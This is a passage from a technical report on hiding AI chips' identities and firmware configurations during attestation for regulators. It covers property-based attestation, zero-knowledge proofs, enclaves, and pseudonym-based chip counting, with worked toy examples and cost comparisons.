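Some parties may not have an agency that they both trust. Chen, Löhr and colleagues (2008), in *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party*, have the platform and the verifier agree on a list of acceptable measurements, m₁ to mₙ. The TPM commits to its measurement and signs C as before. The host and the verifier then each compute a value for every entry on the list:

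yⱼ = C / g^mⱼ mod P

For the entry that matches the machine's real measurement, g^m cancels and leaves h^r. The host knows r, so it can use h^r as a public key and r as the secret key. It makes a ring signature with all n values. The ring consists of one machine's possible configurations, so the signature hides which configuration the machine has, but not which machine signed.

The ring signature combines n Schnorr proofs. A prover can fake the answer to a challenge it picks itself, and the host does this for every entry on the list except the real one. But a hash fixes the sum of all n challenges, so the host cannot choose the last one and needs a real secret key to answer it. If the machine's measurement were not on the list, finding such a key would mean working out the hidden relation between g and h.

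### Six firmware versions

Suppose a regulator approves six firmware versions for an AI chip and requires the property "runs approved firmware with confidential computing on". The measurement covers the firmware and the setting, so the six versions give twelve possible measurements, six of which have the property. The chip runs version 4 with confidential computing on.

Today the verifier would see the version and the setting. Under the 2006 protocol, it would see the name of the property, the chip's signature on C, and a proof that the agency certified the contents of C. If the agency publishes its certificates, the verifier also knows there are six possibilities. Under the 2008 protocol, it would see the six measurements it agreed to, the signed C, and a ring signature.

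Small numbers show how the ring hides the version. Let g = 2, h = 3 and P = 23, and let the six measurements be 1 to 6. The chip has m = 4 and picks r = 2, so C = 2^4 · 3^2 = 144, which is 6 modulo 23. Dividing 6 by 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 modulo 23 gives 3, 13, 18, 9, 16 and 8. The fourth value, 9, is 3^2, and the host knows the exponent 2. With numbers of realistic size, the host could not find the exponents for the other five values, and the verifier could not tell which of the six exponents the host knew.

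The verifier can still guess which version a chip is running, and if 95 per cent of chips run the newest version, guessing that one will usually be right. A verifier can also repeat the protocol with different lists. If the chip passes with versions 1 to 4 and again with versions 4 to 6, it must be running version 4. Chen and colleagues (2008) therefore recommend that platforms refuse short lists and have a policy against repeated queries of this kind.

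Neither protocol by itself hides which chip is attesting, but both papers allow the TPM to sign C with DAA.

### Costs and trust

| | Proxy (2004) | Certified configurations (2006) | Agreed list (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides which configurations qualify | Certifiers the verifier accepts | An offline agency | The verifier and the platform's owner |
| Who learns the exact configuration | The proxy | Nobody outside the machine | Nobody outside the machine |
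| Whom the verifier trusts, besides the chip's maker | The certifiers and the proxy | The agency | Nobody else, if it can judge the list itself |
| Extra work for the chip | None | One commitment | One commitment |
| Size of the host's proof | A short signed statement | About 800 bytes for any number of configurations | 20 bytes per configuration, plus 20 |

The sizes are based on the parameters suggested in the papers, which are too small by today's standards. With those parameters, the ring signature is shorter for lists of up to about 40 configurations. It would need 140 bytes for a list of six and about 20 kilobytes for a list of a thousand, and a data centre could easily handle either.

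The 2008 TPM specification had no command to create and sign a commitment to a stored measurement, though a firmware change could have added one. A GPU would need a similar change and would also have to stop sending its measurements and version numbers in the clear.

A GPU might not need the commitment. Chen and colleagues (2008) also considered giving the TPM the whole list and having it sign a yes or no. They preferred to share the work with the host because a long list would strain the TPM's memory. Comparing one measurement with six others is a much smaller task, and the verifier already trusts the chip's protected firmware to measure correctly. For a short list of approved versions, a signed yes would probably be the simplest way to hide the version.

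### When one version proves faulty

Suppose version 4 turns out to have a flaw that lets an operator read a customer's data. With an agreed list, the verifier would drop version 4 and accept only the other five. A proxy would stop honouring version 4's certificate.

In the 2006 protocol, the old certificate still satisfies its equation, and the agency cannot recall the copies. It publishes version 4's measurement on a list of withdrawn configurations, and each host must then prove that its hidden measurement is not on the list. The host and the verifier compute y₄ = C / g^m₄. The host picks a random number β and sends:

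D = (h^r / y₄)^β

It also proves in zero knowledge that it used the r inside C. If the chip runs version 4, then y₄ equals h^r, so D is 1 and the verifier rejects the attestation. For any other version, D is not 1.

The published check uses the same β for every entry on the list, which reveals the version once the list has two entries. Suppose the agency has withdrawn m₁ and m₂, giving D₁ and D₂. The verifier can test any candidate m by checking whether D₁^(m₂ − m) equals D₂^(m₁ − m), which is true only for the chip's real measurement. With six possible versions, this takes a few moments. Choosing a separate β for each entry would block the test.

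Even then, a verifier could misuse the check. Chen and colleagues (2006) let the host and verifier negotiate the list of withdrawn configurations, so a verifier that named five of the six versions would learn whether the chip ran the sixth. A host would be safer if it accepted only lists signed by the agency.

The agency could instead let certificates expire. The property's name is public, so it could include a month. The agency would then issue the next month's certificates only for the five sound versions. Sadeghi and Stüble call short validity periods a simple but unsatisfying solution. With monthly certificates, a chip running version 4 could keep passing for up to a month after someone discovered the flaw.

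A withdrawal can also reveal which firmware version a chip was running. If the verifier can recognise the chip under a pseudonym, and the chip passes on Monday but fails on Tuesday after version 4 is withdrawn, it was probably running version 4. Giving operators time to update first would hide this, but the verifier would accept faulty firmware for longer.

### Properties that a measurement can settle

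The protocols assume that somebody can say which measurements have the property. This is reasonable when the property concerns the code or settings that a chip loads, such as whether the firmware is on an approved list, debugging is off, or confidential computing is on. Even then, a measurement usually describes the chip as it started, so someone who later exploits a flaw in approved firmware may leave the measurement unchanged.

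*Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (2022) sketches property-based attestation for data-centre accelerators. Each configuration change produces a different register value, which the user compares with the hardware vendor's list of approved values. The user learns whether the configuration is acceptable, but the scheme does not hide which configuration is in use.

Measurements can also cover data. *PAL\*M* (2026) applies property attestation to large generative models, using software that hashes the inputs and outputs relevant to each property. As with firmware, the verifier must get its reference values from an authority it trusts.

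### Properties that need a trustworthy counter

A measurement records which code a chip loaded but not how much work the chip then did. A regulator might want proof that a chip performed fewer than a given number of operations in a quarter, or that it did no training. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes the quantity of compute used among the facts that chips might one day report. It discusses components such as secure meters and monotonic counters, which can only go up, and notes that the hardware might have to resist tampering by states.

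Current GPUs keep counts of their activity, but a regulator could not trust those counts. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a host with sufficient privileges can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log.

Readings would be informative if they were not falsified. The classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) distinguished training from other work with high accuracy, using nine built-in readings, such as power draw and memory use, sampled once a second on nine GPU models. Rahman and Tajdari also tested it against 20 families of techniques for disguising training, which goes beyond the cooperative tests that Ansari cites. It caught most of the disguised training but did considerably worse on the hardest cases.

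A cloud provider could use such a classifier on its customers because the provider controls the host. Rahman and Tajdari have to assume that an operator that owns the hardware cannot alter the counters or feed false readings to the monitor. Software alone cannot guarantee this, so the result shows how useful a protected counter would be but does not establish that one exists.

Monfared and colleagues try to do without the counters. They send a GPU puzzles at random times and measure how long the answers take. In one test, the GPU must keep a large block of random data in its own memory. If the operator has moved the block elsewhere to make room for other work, reading it takes measurably longer. They present these timings as heuristic indicators rather than proofs, so an agency could hardly certify a property based on them.

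*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tests an auditor-owned probe that measures the current a GPU draws. The researchers recorded 1,610 traces, including 680 from workloads designed to evade detection. The probe bypasses the operator's software, but someone has to install it, so the auditor learns where the machine is.

A future chip with a protected counter could sign a commitment to the count, and a zero-knowledge proof could then show that the count was below a limit. The cryptography for this is much more developed than the counter.

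### Properties that no chip can observe

A chip cannot detect what a computation is for. Someone designing a vaccine and someone designing a weapon might run the same program and multiply matrices of the same size. The chip also cannot detect who ultimately uses it. It could prove that a job arrived with a signature from a particular key, but not who controlled the key or who that person was working for.

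A cloud provider could check a customer's documents and sign a statement about them, which the chip could include in its evidence. The verifier would then be relying on the provider's statement, and the chip's signature would not make that statement any more reliable. This is a serious limit for export enforcement, because a chip that never moves and always runs approved firmware could still be used by someone its licence excludes.

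### Who decides that the property holds

Property-based attestation moves much of the verifier's trust to whoever defines and certifies the property. Chen and colleagues (2006) say that both sides must trust the certifying agency fully, but that such agencies are normally liable only for intentional misbehaviour, not for weaknesses they failed to find. Sadeghi and Stüble acknowledge that working out a configuration's properties is difficult in practice, if not impossible. *Modelling Dynamic Trust with Property Based Attestation in Trusted Platforms* argues that attested properties can remain ambiguous even when the measurements are sound. Calling firmware "approved" could mean that someone searched it for security flaws, that it enforces a licence condition, or only that the manufacturer released it.

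Hiding the configuration makes a certifier's mistakes harder to catch, because a regulator that sees only "approved" instead of a version number cannot look up that version's known flaws. For AI chips, the obvious certifier would be the manufacturer.

Defenders of property certificates can reply that exact measurements require much the same trust. When firmware is proprietary, the verifier cannot compute the reference values itself. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) notes that the verifier can confirm that a program with a given hash is running, but not what the program does. A certificate at least states what its issuer is vouching for, and the issuer need not be the manufacturer. A regulator could accept certificates only from its own laboratory, or require one from each of two countries.

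This is a good reply for a verifier that could not have evaluated the firmware anyway. It is weaker for a government agency that has the skill to do so, because the agency would lose the chance to judge each chip for itself. Such an agency would do better with an agreed list.

Publishing the list of certified configurations would let outsiders find the certifier's mistakes. But Sadeghi and Stüble point out that a verifier could then exclude a configuration it disliked by accepting only properties whose lists omit that configuration. They prefer a protocol that lets the certifier keep the list secret. Export oversight probably needs a public list more than a secret one, since an operator might lose its licence over a certifier's error.

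Imamura's proposal reduces the trust in whoever supplies the reference values, without publishing the code:

1. A build program runs inside secure hardware and compiles the private source code. The hardware signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the measurement of the finished program.
2. An audit program, also inside secure hardware, tests the same source. The hardware signs the results together with the hash of the source.
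3. When a device attests, the verifier checks that its measurement matches the build statement and that both statements contain the same source hash.

The verifier can inspect the build and audit programs but never sees the source code. It has to trust those programs and the maker of the secure hardware, which could be a different company from the GPU's manufacturer. It still sees the measurement, so it can tell which version of the firmware is running but not what the firmware contains. An agency could hide the version too by certifying every version that passes the audit and using the 2006 protocol.

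So far, Imamura has demonstrated the audit on an Intel processor, using a tool that looks for security flaws in Python code. Auditing GPU firmware would be much harder. A developer could also run many audits and present only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises verifiers to specify in advance which audits they require. Even a required audit can miss problems, because a program that handles a tool's random inputs without failing may still fail on others. A formal proof can establish more, but only that the program meets a written specification, so someone still has to define exactly what "approved" means.

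## What zero-knowledge proofs remove from trust and what they leave

Direct anonymous attestation needs a chip that can make a special kind of signature, and the property-based protocols need one that can sign a commitment. A more general zero-knowledge proof could work with the ordinary reports that chips already sign, and hide both the chip's identity and its configuration. The chip's host machine would check the report and send the regulator a proof that the report passed, instead of the report.

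### The statement

The host would prove that it holds a certificate chain ending at the manufacturer's root and a signature over evidence that contains the verifier's random number, and that the evidence satisfies rule R.

In an NVIDIA GPU's chain, the root key certifies a key for the chip model. The model key certifies the provisioner's key, which certifies the device key, which certifies the attestation key. Call these four certificates c₁ to c₄, the report E and the signature on it σ. The host proves that it knows all six and that they meet five conditions:

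1. The root key verifies c₁, and the key in each certificate verifies the next one.
2. The key in c₄ verifies σ as a signature on E.
3. E contains the regulator's nonce, N.
4. None of the certificates is on the revocation list, L.
5. E satisfies R.

| Public | Hidden |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer's root key | The four certificates, which identify the chip |
| The nonce N | The signature σ |
| The rule R, including any list of approved measurements | The report E, with its measurements and version numbers |
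| The revocation list L | Which of the approved measurements E matches |

The host must prove that it knows these values. Proving only that they exist would be worthless, because a valid signature exists for every possible report, even a false one. But nobody without the secret key has a practical way to find that signature. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) distinguish proofs of knowledge from other proofs for a similar reason in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*.

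The revocation list would change current practice, in which the verifier asks NVIDIA about particular certificates. A regulator cannot do this without seeing the certificates. The host could ask instead and prove that NVIDIA's signed answer was favourable, but NVIDIA would learn which GPU someone was checking, and the host might reuse an old answer. NVIDIA's token records whether the nonce in the answer matches the one in the query, but this does not prevent reuse if the host chose the nonce. A published list avoids both problems.

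### Using the signatures that chips already make

The chip signs its report as it does now. The host, which already passes the report and certificates to the verifier, would run the verifier's checks itself, and proof software would convert that run into a proof. Operators could therefore add the scheme to GPUs already in use by updating the host's software. *zk-X509* (2026) takes this approach with certificates in X.509, the standard format, and proves a whole chain and its revocation status without special hardware.

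As with DAA, this arrangement hides nothing from the operator, who controls the host. It also has no equivalent of the DAA pseudonym, so one GPU could pass for many. The host could add a hash of the basename and the chip's public key, but a manufacturer with a list of those keys could hash each one with the basename and find the match.

### Why a signature check is costly to prove

Intel's and Amazon's attestations use ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve signature that an ordinary processor can verify in a fraction of a millisecond. Proving that the verification succeeded takes far more work, because a proof system represents every statement as equations modulo its own prime, and the signature uses arithmetic modulo a different prime.

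Suppose the proof system works modulo 101 and the signature modulo 23, and the host must prove that 7 × 9 equals 17 modulo 23. It supplies the quotient, 2, and proves that 7 × 9 = 2 × 23 + 17. It must also prove that the quotient is small. Otherwise it could claim the answer was 5 and supply a quotient of 64, because 64 × 23 + 5 is 1,477, which equals 63 modulo 101. Real signatures use numbers of 256 bits or more, so the software usually has to split each number into pieces and prove the size of every piece. Verifying one signature involves thousands of these multiplications.

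Hashing adds to the computation a proof requires because it scrambles individual bits. Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues explain in *Confidential Computing Proofs* (2024) that a proof system can encode some operations directly but needs an equation for every bit in others. Certificate fields also vary in length, and finding one without revealing where it starts or how long it is requires special techniques.

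Engineers can write the equations for a particular check by hand, which takes time and expertise, or they can use a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which proves that an ordinary program ran correctly on a simulated processor. With a zkVM they can reuse existing verification code, but the proof has to cover every instruction the code executes.

### Measured costs

Many of the best measurements concern digital identity documents, whose signatures resemble those on attestation reports. The phone figures below come from eid-privacy's *Longfellow*, a profile of a proof system that Google developed for such documents. The figures for Crescent, a system that does most of its computation once per document and reuses the result, come from eid-privacy's *crescent longfellow showdown* (2025). The estimate for web certificates is from Russinovich and colleagues. The Intel figure is from *Leverage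 Zero Knowledge in SGX Remote Attestation*, a post by developers who ran Intel's verification steps in a zkVM.

| What was proved | Hardware | Proving time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ECDSA signature | Phone | About 60 milliseconds | – |
| A mobile identity document | Phone | About 1.2 seconds | Proof of about 300 KB |
| A signed web credential, one-time step | Workstation | 20 seconds | 593 MB |
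| A mobile driving licence, one-time step | Workstation | 140 seconds | 1.1 GB |
| A chain of web certificates | – | One to two minutes (estimate) | 3 million equations |
| An Intel processor's attestation | 64-core server without a GPU | 8 hours | – |

The slowest proof took about 25,000 times as long to generate as the identity-document proof on a phone. The statements being proved and the hardware differ, but much of the gap probably comes from using a zkVM instead of equations written for one task. The developers called their eight-hour proving time too slow and expected to outsource the proving.

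None of these figures is for a GPU attestation report. A proof over an NVIDIA report would need to cover five signatures, which would take about 0.3 seconds at the phone's speed, but the rest of the work would take longer. The identity document took about 20 times as long as a single signature, and eid-privacy reports that parsing the document takes the most computation in both Longfellow and Crescent. Speeds may also differ between manufacturers' attestations. Marlin's *On-chain verification of AWS Nitro Enclave attestations* notes that Amazon's certificates use the P-384 curve, which has longer numbers than the P-256 curve common in identity documents.

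A carefully written proof over a GPU report might therefore take between a few seconds and a few minutes on a server. If it took one minute, a host with eight GPUs, each checked once a day, would spend eight minutes a day on proofs. If it took eight hours, the host would need 64 hours to prove one day's reports.

Some services already use proofs over processor attestations, but mainly to make checking cheaper. According to Espresso Systems' *ZK Attestation Verification*, a change in the fees for computation on the Ethereum blockchain made it infeasible to check Amazon attestations there directly, so Espresso now submits proofs. datachainlab's *zkDCAP*, which verifies Intel attestations, has the same purpose. Its public output includes the measurement of the program running on the processor, the processor's security status and any relevant security advisories. A version designed for privacy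 would have to hide all of these and output only the public inputs and confirmation that the check passed.

### Which assumptions change

| Assumption | Effect of the proof | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's root certifies only genuine chips | Leaves it | A false certificate with a valid signature passes the same checks |
| Nobody has extracted the device key | Leaves it | A stolen key can sign any report |
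| The measurement is true and complete | Leaves it | The proof covers the report, not the chip |
| Approved firmware is good | Leaves it | Comparing hashes does not examine the code |
| Reference values are correct and current | Leaves it | The host may also be able to choose old ones |
| The evidence is fresh | Leaves it | The proof still has to contain the regulator's nonce |
| Whoever checks the report keeps it confidential | Removes it | Only the host reads the report |
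| Whoever checks the report gives an honest result | Removes it | The regulator can check the proof |
| The proof software is correct | Adds it | One missing equation can let a false statement pass |
| The proof system's set-up was honest | Adds it in some systems | Someone who kept its secret numbers could forge proofs |

A proof leaves every assumption about the chip in place. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can in principle produce valid reports of any measurement without having the chip. Those reports would also satisfy the five conditions, so the host could make a sound proof about a chip that doesn't exist.

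Hiding the evidence can make a forgery harder to notice. Suppose someone extracts a GPU's key and uses it to sign reports at two data centres. Seeing the same device number at both would alert a verifier to a problem, but anonymous proofs hide that number.

An accurate measurement can also leave out something important. According to Gloria Z, when the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design for private AI processing, it emphasised incomplete measurements as a source of vulnerabilities. If a measurement omits settings that affect what a program does, an operator can change the program's behaviour without changing the hash. Outsiders would struggle to rule this out for GPUs. Gu (2026) lists the lack of public specifications as an obstacle to understanding NVIDIA's confidential computing. CENSUS's *challenging the boundaries of cc*, an evaluation that used Intel's and NVIDIA's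 attestation services, found that nobody could independently verify some of the firmware that the rest of the system depends on.

Reference values need more care inside a proof because the host supplies them. Intel's service can return security information that is up to about a year out of date, so a processor with a recently discovered flaw might still pass. To let the verifier reject old versions, datachainlab publishes the version number of the information the host used. A program inside a proof also has no reliable clock. Publishing the period during which all the reference data are valid lets the verifier compare it with the current date. A regulator could avoid most of these complications by supplying the list of approved measurements itself.

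The nonce cannot prevent the delay caused by slow proving. If a proof takes eight hours to generate, it describes the chip as it was eight hours before the proof was finished.

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust intermediaries. Under Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA or the operator could misreport the integrity check's result to a regulator. With a proof, the host cannot turn a fail into a pass, and NVIDIA doesn't need to see the report. The proof only prevents someone from misrepresenting the evidence, so the regulator still has to trust that the evidence itself is true.

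In exchange, the regulator has to trust the proof software. Without the size check in the example above, a host could prove that 7 × 9 equals 5 modulo 23, and a similar mistake in real software could let it prove that an invalid signature is valid. Russinovich and colleagues stress that the verifier must review how the software implements the statement, because the verifier never sees the details of a particular run. Balan and colleagues note that zero-knowledge proofs have no widely adopted standard, so a regulator could not simply specify one.

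Trust in the set-up would be easier to avoid. Some proof systems depend on public numbers, and whoever generates them must then discard the secrets used to make them. The developers who proved Intel attestations use one of these systems, Groth16, for the final step because its proofs are cheap to check on a blockchain. A regulator checking proofs on an ordinary server doesn't need that and could choose a system like Longfellow, which has no trusted set-up.

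This kind of proof may also protect anonymity for longer than today's DAA. Russinovich and colleagues explain that zero-knowledge proofs are typically statistically independent of the hidden values. If a system has this property, a quantum computer could forge new ECDSA reports but could not identify the chips behind old proofs in a regulator's archive.

### An enclave that releases only a verdict

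An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. It can attest to the program it is running. Russinovich and colleagues argue that an enclave can do much the same job as a zero-knowledge proof. For a GPU, their method would work like this:

1. The enclave loads a public program containing the rule and the regulator's nonce.
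2. The host gives it the GPU's report and certificates.
3. The program runs all the usual checks.
4. If they pass, the program asks the processor to sign an attestation of the program, the rule and the nonce.

The regulator checks this attestation and learns that the GPU passed, but not which GPU it was or what firmware it runs. The signature carries no information about the report because the processor measures the program and its public inputs before the enclave receives the report. Intel already supplies an enclave that verifies attestations from Intel processors, and *SRAS* (2024) notes that the recipient of a result can also verify that enclave's identity.

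The program must be public, like the audit programs in Imamura's proposal, or the regulator would have to trust whoever supplied its reference measurement.

An enclave runs at close to the processor's normal speed, whereas producing a zero-knowledge proof takes several orders of magnitude more computing than the computation it covers. The regulator can check either one quickly. Russinovich and colleagues report that a laptop can check an Intel enclave's attestation, which is about 2,400 bytes, in 27 milliseconds. Basic zero-knowledge proofs can be as small as 64 bytes and take under a millisecond to check, and one system's proofs about large computations are about 9 kilobytes and take about 100 milliseconds to check.

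The enclave's disadvantage is that it requires trust in a second piece of hardware. An operator who wanted a false pass could get one by breaking either the GPU or the processor that contains the enclave. If an accidental, undetected error flips a bit during the check, the enclave may also sign a wrong verdict, whereas a zero-knowledge proof will fail to verify.

Gloria Z considers physical attacks on enclaves relatively easy for a state that owns the machines. She also thinks an international agreement that relied only on hardware vendors based in one country would probably be unacceptable. These objections already apply to the GPU's own attestation, so they do not automatically favour a zero-knowledge proof. But a regulator that accepted a GPU maker's key might not want to depend on a processor maker's key as well.

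The enclave's attestation can also identify the processor that made it. Russinovich and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers may insist on this identification to check that the processor has not been revoked. If the processor and the GPU are in the same server, hiding the GPU's number while revealing the processor's achieves little. Many operators could instead send their reports to one enclave in a neutral data centre. This shared enclave would resemble the privacy authority that DAA replaced, except that hardware would prevent whoever ran it from reading the reports.

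*Proof of Cloud* (2025) considers the same choice for customers of cloud companies, whose certificates often reveal the region where a machine is running. The customer's own protected virtual machine could read the certificates and release a single bit. Or it could make a zero-knowledge proof, which anyone could check, that the certificate chain belongs to an approved cloud company. According to the paper, the main difficulty will probably be persuading cloud companies to publish the lists that the proof needs.

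The enclave's speed is only a minor advantage for a daily attestation check, because the check is a small computation. If a proof takes a minute or less, avoiding a second hardware vendor is probably worth the extra time. An enclave would be more attractive for a quick trial, since it can reuse existing verification code and nobody has to write equations for it.

### Proofs of the AI computation itself

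A zero-knowledge proof could in principle cover a chip's computation as well as its attestation. Proving the computation would be a much larger task, because verifying an attestation report involves a few signatures, whereas training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Existing systems mostly prove inference. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes alpha results from the launch of the Attestable system, using a 31-billion-parameter model and one H100. The developers reported 53 tokens per second on a 16,000-token sequence, with proofs of about 4 to 8 megabytes. They did not publish the total proving time or the memory required, so the overhead relative to ordinary inference is hard to judge.

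Training is harder to prove. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that proving a training run would multiply the computation required by about 500,000. Earlier proof systems also replace the GPU's floating-point numbers with exact arithmetic modulo a prime. GPUs round their results, and the order in which they add numbers can change the answer, so these systems prove a slightly different computation from the one that took place.

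Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only a random sample:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's architecture, the dataset and the initial weights.
2. During training, the GPUs hash selected intermediate results at every step, and a separate device hashes the traffic between machines.
3. Once the developer can no longer change the published hashes, an auditor picks some of the steps at random.
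4. The developer reloads the saved weights for those steps and runs them again.
5. A zkVM proves that the results match the published hashes and that a random sample of the calculations is correct.

They estimate that this would add about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, not counting making the proofs. Much of that comes from forcing GPUs to produce exactly the same result each time, which added 1.6 to 8.2 per cent in tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. Nobody has tested the whole design at scale. They expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token.

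Even this design needs trusted hardware. A developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never happened, so the auditor needs independent evidence of the network traffic. The stronger version uses a recording device that the auditor owns and installs, but installing it reveals the site to the auditor. The weaker version uses a network card that attests to its own firmware, so it depends on a manufacturer's keys, as GPU attestation does.

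In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran safety benchmarks on an 8-billion-parameter model inside one of Amazon's enclaves, which kept the model secret from the auditor and the test data secret from the developer. This cost about 2.2 times as much as running the benchmarks on an ordinary processor, a much smaller overhead than that of most zero-knowledge systems. Everyone involved had to trust Amazon's hardware. Running the same audit on several makers' enclaves would let each party choose which result to believe, but a flaw in any one of the enclaves could then leak the model.

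Proving that a declared training run was honest does not rule out other runs. Gloria Z estimates that 1 per cent of a 10,000-GPU data centre's capacity could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days, enough to reach the strict threshold in one proposed AI treaty.

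## Counting chips and adding up totals without naming them

A regulator needs to know how many chips an operator has before it can judge how much computing the operator could do outside its declared jobs. With ordinary attestation it could count the device numbers, but with anonymous reports it needs another way to notice when one chip reports twice. DAA's pseudonyms provide one because a chip's pseudonym stays the same under one basename and changes under another, a property cryptographers call controlled linkability.

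### A repeat within a quarter

In the toy version modulo 23, a chip's pseudonym is H(basename)^f. Suppose the first quarter's basename now hashes to 3 and the next quarter's to 4.

| Chip's secret | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3^4 = 81, which is 12 | 4^4 = 256, which is 3 |
| 7 | 3^7 = 2,187, which is 2 | 4^7 = 16,384, which is 8 |

If the regulator receives three valid reports in the first quarter, with the pseudonyms 12, 2 and 12, it knows that two chips sent them. In the second quarter it receives reports with the pseudonyms 3 and 8 and again counts two chips. The regulator should not be able to tell from the pseudonyms which of these chips was 12 in the first quarter.

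With numbers this small, they do show it, because anyone can find a chip's secret by trial. An observer could also notice that 4 is 3^3 modulo 23, so each chip's second pseudonym is the cube of its first. The powers of 3 take only 11 different values modulo 23, so a twelfth chip would have to share a pseudonym with another, and the regulator would undercount.

Real groups must be much larger to hide anything. In a group with about 2^256 elements, two chips will almost never share a pseudonym by accident, and hashing the basename prevents anyone from knowing how one quarter's base relates to the next quarter's.

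*Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (Catarineu, Claßen et al., 2018) describes a system that used this method in browsers to collect anonymous data from a few million users, including search queries for the search engine Cliqz. Its basenames combined the name of a service with a time period, and the server dropped any message whose pseudonym it had seen before. The system kept its secrets in ordinary software instead of a TPM. Checking a message took 6.8 milliseconds on one processor core, so a regulator could check reports from 10,000 chips in a little over a minute.

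The basename's exact wording matters because different wordings hash to unrelated values. Cliqz wanted each user to submit a given search query only once a day, so it included the query in the basename. But a user could have submitted both "hotels in paris" and "hotel paris", so the system has to reduce such variants to one standard text before hashing. A regulator should likewise work out the correct basename itself and reject any other, because accepting both "Q1 2027" and "2027 Q1" would let every chip count twice.

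### One basename for each operator, or one for all

If the basename includes the operator's name, the regulator can count the same chip once for each of two operators. Suppose operator A's basename hashes to 3 and operator B's hashes to 4. The chip with the secret 4 then appears as 12 in A's fleet and as 3 in B's, so the regulator counts two chips. The chip doesn't have to move, because B could forward the regulator's request over the internet to one of A's machines. If all operators use the same basename, and it hashes to 3, the chip appears as 12 in both fleets and the regulator notices the duplicate.

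A shared basename also reveals more about legitimate business. If a chip reports for A in January and for B in March, the regulator can link the two reports and so learn of a sale or a lease. If regulators in several countries shared a basename, they could follow chips across borders in the same way. Smyth and colleagues call this cross-verifier linkability.

Using two kinds of report could avoid much of this conflict. Catarineu and colleagues let a sender sign one message several times with different basenames, each enforcing a different limit. Similarly, a chip could send routine integrity reports under its operator's basename and, once a quarter, a census report under a basename that all operators share. The census report would contain only what the count requires. The regulator could then catch double counting without being able to link A's routine reports to B's, provided the chip didn't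 send both kinds of report at the same moment.

*BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2025), a draft for the research arm of the internet standards bodies, gives a fictional example of a different arrangement. A company buying hazardous chemicals uses a different pseudonym with each vendor, so the vendors cannot link its purchases. The vendors report all sales to a monitor. The company gives the monitor the secret behind its pseudonyms, which lets the monitor add up the company's purchases.

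A monitor for AI chips could detect double counting in the same way, but it could also recognise each chip under every basename, past or future, which is much more than a quarterly census would reveal. The secret would also have to leave the chip, and DAA relies on keeping it there.

### How long a basename should last

A long period helps the regulator see trends but gives the chip less privacy. Ge and Tate note in *A Direct Anonymous Attestation Scheme for Embedded Devices* that a very short period gives almost complete anonymity.

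Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips and 9,700 of them report each day. If the basename changes daily, the regulator cannot tell whether the same 300 chips are always missing. If it changes quarterly, the regulator can count the different pseudonyms that appear during the quarter. The count would reach nearly 10,000 if the operator had been taking different chips offline for maintenance, but would stay at 9,700 if it had lost 300 chips. However, a quarterly basename also links about 90 daily reports from each chip, so the regulator can see when a particular chip changed its firmware or stopped reporting.

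A protocol can also limit how often a chip reports without linking its reports. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) presents a credential that its holder can use anonymously up to n times in each period. Catarineu and colleagues achieve a similar limit by adding a number to the basename. If a chip could use the numbers 0 to 12 in a quarter, it could send 13 weekly reports that did not link, but a fourteenth would repeat a pseudonym. Thirteen such reports could come from one chip or from 13, so a regulator counting chips would have to count only reports with the same number.

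A chip can also be counted twice if it gets a new secret partway through the period. In the browser system, the issuer changes its key every three days and users obtain new secrets, so their old and new signatures no longer link. Catarineu and colleagues therefore recommend that a basename's period be shorter than the life of the issuer's key. For a quarterly census, the chips' certificates would have to last at least a quarter.

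The original DAA scheme handles renewal differently. The TPM derives f from a permanent seed, the issuer's long-term key and a counter value that the host chooses. Smyth and colleagues observe that a device's signatures under the same basename can still be linked if the issuer replaces the key it uses to certify devices. This would keep a chip from being counted twice after a routine renewal. The host could still get a new f by changing the counter value, which is another reason for the issuer to limit each chip to one valid certificate.

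The operator also needs some protection against a regulator that reuses an old basename to link reports from two quarters. Smyth and colleagues recommend that each basename include the service's details and the basename's start and expiry dates. The host could then refuse an expired basename without remembering every one it had used.

Kalos and Bernstein also address the danger that a future quantum computer could link pseudonyms in old records. Their draft gives each holder N secrets instead of one, and calculates the exponent for a basename as:

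f = s₀ + s₁·z + s₂·z² + … + s₍N−1₎·z^(N−1)

Here s₀, s₁ and so on are the secrets, and z is a hash of the basename. A quantum computer could recover the exponent behind each pseudonym. But if an observer has fewer than N pseudonyms, each with a different basename, any combination of exponents is consistent with some set of N secrets, so the observer cannot tell which pseudonyms come from the same chip. The draft does not yet include a proof of this property. A chip that reported quarterly for ten years would make 40 reports, so it would need at least 41 secrets.

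### Adding up hidden numbers

Sometimes a regulator needs only a total, such as the number of chips at all of an operator's sites or the number of operations they performed. The commitments used in property-based attestation, C = g^m · h^r mod P, make this possible because multiplying them adds the hidden numbers:

C₁ · C₂ = g^(m₁ + m₂) · h^(r₁ + r₂) mod P

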